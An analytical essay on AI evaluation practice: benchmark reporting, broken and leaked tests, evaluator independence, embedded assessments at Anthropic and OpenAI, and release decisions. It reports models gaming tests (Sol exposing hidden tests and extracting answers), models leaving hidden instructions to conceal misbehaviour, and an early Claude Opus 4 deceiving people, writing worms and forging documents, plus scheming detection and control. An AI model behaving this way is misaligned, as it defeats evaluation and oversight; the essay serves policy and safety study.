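Other choices can also affect an OSWorld score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent type commands directly into the computer, while most official baselines could only use the screen, mouse and keyboard. It also used the same model as agent, grader and simulated user. Computer checks decide most of the score and AI judgment contributes 11.53% on average, so any bias of the model toward its own work could have a limited effect.

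The scoring rule matters even more when a model cheats. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. During tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs to reveal hidden tests and extracted source code that contained an expected answer. METR (2026) worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
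|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest of the three estimates from the same runs is at least 24 times the lowest. METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because a model that found a shortcut might have solved the task properly without it. Counting cheating as success rewards a different skill from the one being tested. METR published all three estimates, but a company free to pick one could have described Sol as either unremarkable or astonishing.

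### Broken tasks and leaked answers

A result can also be independent on all six questions and still be wrong if the tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified has models fix real problems in open-source software and runs tests on their fixes. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after people had checked its 500 tasks, and it became a standard part of launch announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

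OpenAI audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those flawed tasks made up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly could have scored only about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models may therefore have had only about three points left to gain, instead of the 19 between the best score and 100%.

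The other problem was contamination, the leak of test questions or answers into training data. The tasks came from public software projects, so developers could easily have trained on them by accident. Contamination also makes results on flawed tests harder to interpret, because if a model passes a test that correct solutions usually fail, it may have memorized the original fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On July 8, less than five months later, it withdrew that recommendation too, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's new audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. That is around 220 of the 731 public tasks.

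OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which tests people trust, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also rates that benchmark "Flawed". Repeating a test doesn't reveal this kind of fault, because two careful testers will get the same wrong result from the same broken tasks. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, checked its setup by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That is good practice, but it shows only that the two setups agreed, not that the tasks were sound.

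Keeping the answers secret reduces contamination but makes errors harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so the "v2" in OpenAI's table matters.

### Who pays, and who gets in early

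FrontierMath is also the clearest example of undisclosed funding. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the benchmark, when other models managed less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development, and OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep this quiet until o3 was announced, according to Fortune (2025). Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

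OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, as Epoch discloses and the software company Vellum repeats in its review of Astra. A developer that can study problems of the same kind has an advantage over its competitors, even if it never trains on them. Nobody could take that advantage into account until Epoch disclosed the access. The access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers.

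ARC Prize is much more open about its funding. In its testing policy, it promises to disclose all donors and to give sponsors no access to hidden tasks and no special influence over its benchmarks. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it, and outside academics review the methods. ARC Prize has also announced that five AI companies were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3.

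ARC Prize's fundraising appeal, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, fits awkwardly with that policy. It offers selected donors places in advisory groups that contribute to "next-gen benchmark criteria", and suggests that large donors might join the board. A company that advises on what the next test should measure can benefit without seeing the answers. The appeal dates from before March 2025 and the policy is more recent, so the practice may have changed.

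Benchmark organizations also depend on developers for early access. ARC Prize needed it to publish its Astra results on launch day, and OpenAI's announcement included an enthusiastic quotation from ARC Prize's president. ARC Prize still published the less flattering 62.7% result. A less secure organization might hesitate to do so because the developer can give the next model to someone else. Independence also depends on who controls publication. ARC Prize commits to publishing within 30 days of a model's release and doesn't let sponsors delay a result, while METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on Sol.

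A company can also influence a benchmark by defining what it should measure. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing and reducing risks in AI models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Nvidia wrote its list of risks with Microsoft, and that the list is now part of the Safety Index published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Nvidia and Microsoft both make AI models, and they helped decide what the index counts as a risk.

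Nvidia and Microsoft know what business customers worry about, and the tools are public, so critics can examine them. The index also tests models on legitimate requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. However, the taxonomy is for "enterprise" risks, and a business may care more about leaked customer data than about harm to strangers. The package also includes training methods for fixing the weaknesses it measures. If a developer trains a model against the list the index uses, the model's score could improve more than its safety.

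### Should independent scores be compulsory at launch?

The main reason to require independent results is that they would let customers compare models without relying on the companies that make them. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model. In the same announcement, Astra scored 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below Fable 5.1's 65.7. One index doesn't settle which model is best, but the scores let readers see that OpenAI's claim was disputable.

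Outside tests should also deter exaggeration, because a company that expects someone to check its number on launch day has less to gain from inflating it. The Astra case suggests this works only if readers see both numbers together. ARC Prize published the 62.7% result on the same day, but the 99.9% figure still spread without it.

The cost would be small for a large developer but substantial for a nonprofit. At retail prices, ARC Prize's 12 Astra runs came to about $360,000. Each run cost more than the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's policy, so ARC Prize either made an exception or counts the cap differently. Direct payments from developers to evaluators would create the conflict of interest that independent testing is supposed to avoid. A common fund that all large developers paid into would be better.

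More testing also exposes more of the hidden tasks. To test a closed model, ARC Prize has to send its games to the developer's servers. It requires the developer not to keep them, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. Developers may also use pre-launch tests for practice, as the private testing on LMArena showed.

Benchmarks go out of date quickly. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to last at least three years, but Astra nearly completed it the year it was released. Artificial Analysis replaced its Intelligence Index with a harder version the day after Astra's launch. A law that named a benchmark would soon have companies reporting scores near 100%, and until then it would give whoever ran the benchmark a good deal of power over the industry.

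These problems make a general requirement hard to justify for ordinary capability scores. An overstated puzzle score is unlikely to get anyone killed, but a wrong result about whether a model can help build a weapon could. A narrower rule would provide most of the benefit. A company that publishes a score should disclose how it obtained the score and show any independent result for the same benchmark beside it. Evaluators could publish after launch, within a period like ARC Prize's 30 days, so that a developer wouldn't have to choose a few of them for early access.

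### A minimum specification for a score

A reader needs the following to interpret a benchmark score:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Name, version, subset and number of tasks |
| Scoring | The metric, and how the tester counted partial success, refusals, technical failures and cheating |
| Model | The exact version, the safeguards in place, and whether customers can use it |
| Harness | Tools, memory, reasoning effort and limits on steps or spending |
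| Runs | How many, how much the scores varied, and whether the figure is an average or the best |
| People | Who ran and graded the test, including any AI grader |
| Interests | Who funded the benchmark, and whether the developer has seen tasks or answers |
| Comparisons | Competitors' scores under the same conditions, or a clear warning beside the number |
| Changes | A dated note of any revision and the reason for it |

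Most of this fits in a line or two, with a link to the rest. An entry could report that Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden set of ARC-AGI-3 in one run by ARC Prize, using the Standard harness at maximum effort, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol. A separate entry could report Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features at high effort, mark the figure of about 30% for Sol as OpenAI's estimate, and leave the space for Opus 5 empty.

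## Private evaluators: access, independence and the right to publish

Even an honestly reported benchmark score covers only what a model did on a fixed set of tasks. Developers also make claims about how they trained a model, what it does when their own staff use it, and whether they follow their safety policies. Outsiders can't check these claims just by running the model. They need access to the company's records and employees. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few private evaluators some of this access, on terms that vary a good deal between evaluators.

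### Evaluation, audit and certification

SecureBio measured how often GPT-6.2 Astra refused to help someone evade DNA screening. The result supports a conclusion about one version of the model under the conditions of the test, but it doesn't establish whether the developer's other tests were sound.

An audit compares a company's claims or practices with the evidence for them. METR has audited several of Anthropic's risk reports. For its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, METR (2026) received the unredacted text, and the review covers what Anthropic cut from the public version. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

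METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It reviewed the section on AI systems automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR criticized the argument but didn't show that the risk was higher than Anthropic thought. An auditor can't show that by reviewing a document unless it also has other evidence.

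Certification is a declaration that a product or company meets a published standard. Customers and courts can use a yes or no more easily than a long review, but the answer is only as good as the standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, should see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, but it covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, so it can't be used to certify a model.

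### The argument against testing only the final version

Developers used to bring in outside evaluators after most of the training and close to launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final version miss risks that arise during training and internal use. METR had made a similar argument in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

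The argument starts from the claim that training leaves evidence the finished model may not show. A model that does well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down may be willing to stop, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that kind of test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, has said that outsiders need the training data to tell which. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had started leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehavior from users. An outsider who first saw the model a week before launch could easily have missed that.

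Apollo Research's next premise, from its paper on internal use, is that a company may run a model internally with weaker safeguards than the public version has, and may let it change code and execute commands before anyone has fully assessed it. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description.

Late tests are also less informative if the model recognizes them, which is why Apollo Research wants evaluators to have deeper access.

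A developer could accept all of this and still do the earlier checking itself, so Apollo also has to explain why outsiders should be involved. It concedes that a developer knows its own training runs better than any third party. But it argues that an outsider can read sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more believable without exposing the developer's secrets. Apollo also argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, takes different skills from building models. A specialist organization could employ people with those skills to work with several developers. Apollo admits that this works only if such assessments become normal across the industry.

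The point about credibility seems stronger to me than the one about expertise, since the big developers can hire specialists too.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, takes a middle position. It says that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's own safety work, and that they are most valuable for models near a dangerous threshold.

The AI Security Institute describes a less intrusive option, testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Testers could run a new test when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, the developer adds a major tool, or outside research makes existing models more capable. They would find new abilities earlier but still would not see what the training had rewarded.

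### Leaks, cost and familiarity

Developers mainly object that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

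The worry is reasonable even if every evaluator is honest, because thieves target outside organizations too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets, such as private test questions. These are harder to hide when the evaluator works on the developer's computers.

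But a ban on working for two developers would undercut Apollo's plan to share specialists among several. Separate teams within one organization are a better compromise. METR's team at Anthropic works this way, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for the largest companies. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing a single AI agent on one cybersecurity benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, not counting the engineers' time. People who can do the work are probably scarcer than money. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had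 so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The third objection is that evaluators may become too friendly with the people they are supposed to check. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. But after the 2008 financial crisis, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks.

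METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That worry influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by its findings. Short stays and regular rotation would limit friendships between evaluators and company staff, but six weeks is barely enough time for evaluators to learn how the company works.

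### Anthropic's terms

Dario Amodei pledged on September 12, 2026, that Anthropic would embed evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

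Talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have shifted by October 8. A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague. It withholds customer data and legally privileged material. It also withholds the architecture of its models, because evaluators may work for competitors too.

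Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the hidden text. Other evaluators have fewer rights:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge | None announced |
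| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. For now, Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing, so not every evaluator working with the company has METR's freedom. A trial period is a fair way to find out whether a new partner can keep secrets, but it also lets the company learn how critical the partner is before letting it publish freely.

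### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on November 16. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the statements by OpenAI and Apollo that the blogger Zvi quotes. A dash marks a term that the announcements leave vague.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
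| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after the main training | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Analysis of models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training |
| People and time | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December | — | — |
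| OpenAI's control over people | Chooses which employees Apollo may speak to; Apollo can suggest names | Approves Transluce's embedded staff | — | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | — | — |
| Publication | Two reports, with limits on using employees' statements | One report, with no results on internal-only models | — | Findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

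OpenAI also plans a second METR assessment, this one of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organizations have not agreed on its scope. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. An outsider with only the finished model could test the second claim but would have little evidence about the first and third. Apollo will therefore get relevant training code and data, as well as records of the reasoning and rewards in training runs, and will be able to query intermediate versions of models. This closely follows Apollo's argument about final versions, although OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons.

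### Does OpenAI have a veto?

Apollo writes its own conclusions, and Transluce has editorial control over its report. Both can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions affected what they could conclude. Some coverage suggests that OpenAI can block findings it dislikes, but Apollo's and Transluce's own statements don't support that.

OpenAI can still prevent evaluators from publishing the evidence. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. It is fair to protect the company from rumors this way, since employees can be mistaken. But it is hard to describe a refusal in a way that shows readers how serious the matter was.

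The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models is more troubling. Its staff will study at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released ones. The main reason to embed evaluators is to find risks before release, and Transluce can't publish those results. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will read it. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

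A lawsuit gives OpenAI another reason to be careful about what evaluators publish. California's attorney general sued the company in November over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An embedded evaluator's report could become evidence in a case like that.

### How far OpenAI's program falls short of the pledge

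The narrow scope of the agreements probably matters more than the redactions. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. Zvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has brought in outsiders mostly to evaluate its models and check its tests, and hasn't invited an audit of the company.

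Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Such conversations "help you find your blind spots," she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. This would presumably discourage employees from reporting anything embarrassing.

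Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the program a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI's stated reasons involved improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers have a grievance, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know how the company treats outsiders. Their firing may make current employees more cautious around evaluators, whether or not it was justified.

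OpenAI answers that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to meet employees who aren't on the list. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" and calls the pilot a first step. So the pilot is useful, but it isn't what Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that no investigation is truly independent if the company sets different terms for each investigator. By that standard, Anthropic's program isn't independent either, because its terms also vary by evaluator.

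The Hugging Face investigation shows why the terms matter. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. They praised the access they eventually got.

### Conflicts of interest

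A developer chooses its evaluators, decides what they may see, and sometimes pays them. Each of these gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient.

Payment is the most familiar problem. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase of their partnership. When it announced the partnership, Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that frightened customers away from AI could hurt that business.

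Refusing payment from developers makes an evaluator more independent, but not fully independent. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but they can still deny it access to their models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

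Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say that METR isn't really independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. Shared views could make an evaluator lenient toward a company it likes, or stricter about risks that others would ignore. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report is some evidence that it isn't simply protecting the company, but a sympathetic evaluator could criticize an argument and still share assumptions that an outsider would question.

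Goodfire has a different conflict. It will help OpenAI debug its training, and OpenAI's researchers are the main readers of its findings. Zvi thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but Goodfire would then be a poor choice to evaluate the result, because it would be judging its own work. Since 2002, American law has restricted the consulting that accounting firms may do for companies they audit, for much the same reason.

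### The proposed cures

Under public accreditation, a government body would approve evaluators and could remove those that did poor work. That would protect customers from evaluators with no expertise, but developers could still pick the most lenient approved evaluator. Accreditors also need to know what good work looks like. Chen and colleagues write that this remains unclear for AI agents, so an early rule could lock in weak methods.

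Assigning evaluators to companies prevents companies from choosing their own, and pooled funding means they don't pay their evaluators directly. There is good evidence that the two measures can work together. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, economists led by Esther Duflo randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors hired by the factories themselves, and the factories they audited polluted less.

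The economists made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than a model's hidden intentions. A regulator would also need enough qualified evaluators to assign them at random, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rely on some of the same organizations.

Neither assignment nor pooled funding stops a developer from cutting off an evaluator's access after a bad report. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked in a joint letter for protection from retaliation, independent control of findings and broad access. A law could forbid retaliation, but a company could always claim it ended access for security reasons, and a court might struggle to tell whether that was true. A guaranteed period of access, fixed before the evaluator finds anything, would be easier to enforce.

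The least demanding remedy is to give evaluators the right to state what was withheld. Transluce plans to report every request it makes for more access, OpenAI's answer, and the effect on Transluce's conclusions. Readers can then discount a reassuring finding if OpenAI refused access to the records that mattered most. But evaluators can't report that a record was withheld if they don't know it exists. METR and Redwood could complain about missing transcripts only because they noticed the gaps. Broad access makes this right much more useful, which is a good argument for letting evaluators search internal messages and records themselves.

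Developers do not need to wait for legislation to give evaluators the right to report restrictions. Assigning evaluators and pooling their funding would do more to address the underlying incentives, but these measures need an institution that can collect money from competing companies and choose evaluators fairly.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a general duty to use outside evaluators before release. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The company is exempt from using outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides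 whether the risk is acceptable.

That second exception could become important while evaluators are scarce. The industry's precautions against leaks could make it easier to use, because restrictions on working for more than one developer would make evaluators scarcer. The code requires tests of models but lets the company choose the evaluator, and it doesn't require anything like METR's access to Anthropic.

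Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, which calls for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits are suited to checking a company's practices, which change more slowly than its products, but they are too infrequent to examine each model before launch. At OpenAI's recent pace, a company would launch four or five flagship models between audits.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with private evaluators. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct by auditors. This modest form of accreditation would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it wouldn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 proposed that private bodies approved by the state certify developers, who would then have some legal protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models.

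Legal protection would give companies equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for an undemanding certifier. It could also leave victims worse off if the standard proved too weak. The success of a bill like SB 813 therefore depends heavily on how well the state supervises the certifiers.

President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the one-page document. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, and it doesn't specify how evaluators should work, what they may see or whether they may publish. OpenAI cites the accord in support of its November program, and Anthropic mentions it in its announcement of METR's access. The text is so general that a six-week pilot with approved staff and an open-ended arrangement with six embedded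 evaluators can probably both satisfy it.

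## How test results bear on the decision to release

An evaluator can have excellent access to a model and complete freedom to publish, but still have no say in whether the developer releases it. A test result can serve as advice, a condition or a veto in that decision. If it is advice, the developer may launch anyway. If it is a condition, the developer has promised in advance not to launch until the result meets some standard. If it is a veto, someone outside the company can use the result to stop the launch.

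Most findings by outside testers, including AISI and METR, are advisory. Developers set conditions for themselves in their safety frameworks. Vetoes are rare. China's filing system works like a veto in practice, and the American AI Security Act would give the NSA a similar power. The US government came close to exercising a veto in 2026, when it took Fable 5 away from users and got OpenAI to delay the broad launch of GPT-5.6. But test results had little influence on the Fable 5 decision.

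### What the safety frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that, before release, a model at the High level have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so these conditions don't cover most ordinary faults.

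OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A score above a preset level doesn't automatically determine a model's rating, because the group weighs all the evidence. The framework also gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes it as very unclear about what level of assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide. Outside experts may give opinions, but a negative opinion doesn't block a release.

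Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. Since September 2025, it has called for an internal review before the external launch of a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. The company has to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it judges that case itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to delay a model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors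 can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Both promises apply only to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Neither applies if even one close competitor has weak protections.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The argument is coherent, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

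Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Someone who had pushed for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments, but conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that going from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was a massive change. The summary at the front of the 2025 policy supports this objection, since it doesn't mention competitors.

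In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to do this. If a developer hasn't promised to pause, its test results can inform its decision to release a model but don't oblige it to pause.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer now decide whether the risk is acceptable. If their case rests heavily on the risks that other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors, so their approval is the closest thing to an outside veto in these frameworks. Outside reviewers have less influence. When the policy requires an external review, they get the risk report at about the same time as the board, normally after the chief executive has approved it.

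OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because OpenAI must first confirm that a competitor has released such a model.

California's SB 53 gives self-imposed conditions some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the catastrophic-risk frameworks they publish. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep the documents they wrote for the law separate from their main policies. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover Californian and European rules, it noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. A company might therefore violate a commitment in its main policy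 without breaking the law.

### Four release decisions

The developer made the final decision in each of these cases, and no outsider could have stopped the release with a test result.

| Model | Who found the problem | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research and Anthropic | Anthropic retrained the model and released it in May 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic restricted access in April 2026 |
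| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, with a separate finding by AISI | OpenAI released it in September 2026 but limited its strongest cyber features |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the release in September 2026 |

Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it deceived people at very high rates when deception served its goal. The model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future versions of itself. Apollo thought it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally.

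Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests. It blamed most of this on the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text a business uses to set up the model for its customers. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset containing harmful instructions of this kind. It didn't think the omission was the sole cause, so it also changed the training in other ways.

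Anthropic never released the version that Apollo had tested, so it didn't defy Apollo's advice. But it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It inferred from its own tests of similar situations that the final model behaved roughly like others already on the market. A critic in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it strange to hire Apollo, get that advice and not bring it back for the final model. The criticism seems fair, because repeating Apollo's tests was the most direct way to check whether the repair had worked, even though Anthropic reasonably complained that most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost".

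Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it launched the model with the stricter safeguards that a model above the threshold would need.

**Claude Mythos Preview.** Anthropic restricted this model because of its hacking ability, perhaps before it had AISI's results. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't seem to have required the restriction, since the February version has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Anthropic acted on its own judgment, which shows that developers sometimes do more than they have promised, but it was also free not to restrict the model.

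**GPT-6 Astra.** On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

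In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. So in 25 days it went from suspecting that a model was Critical to deciding what a Critical model needed and concluding that Astra had it. During that time, it paused work that failed to meet its new security controls and continued some of the rest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company still intended to revise the framework. Meeting the condition did take real resources, since the new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

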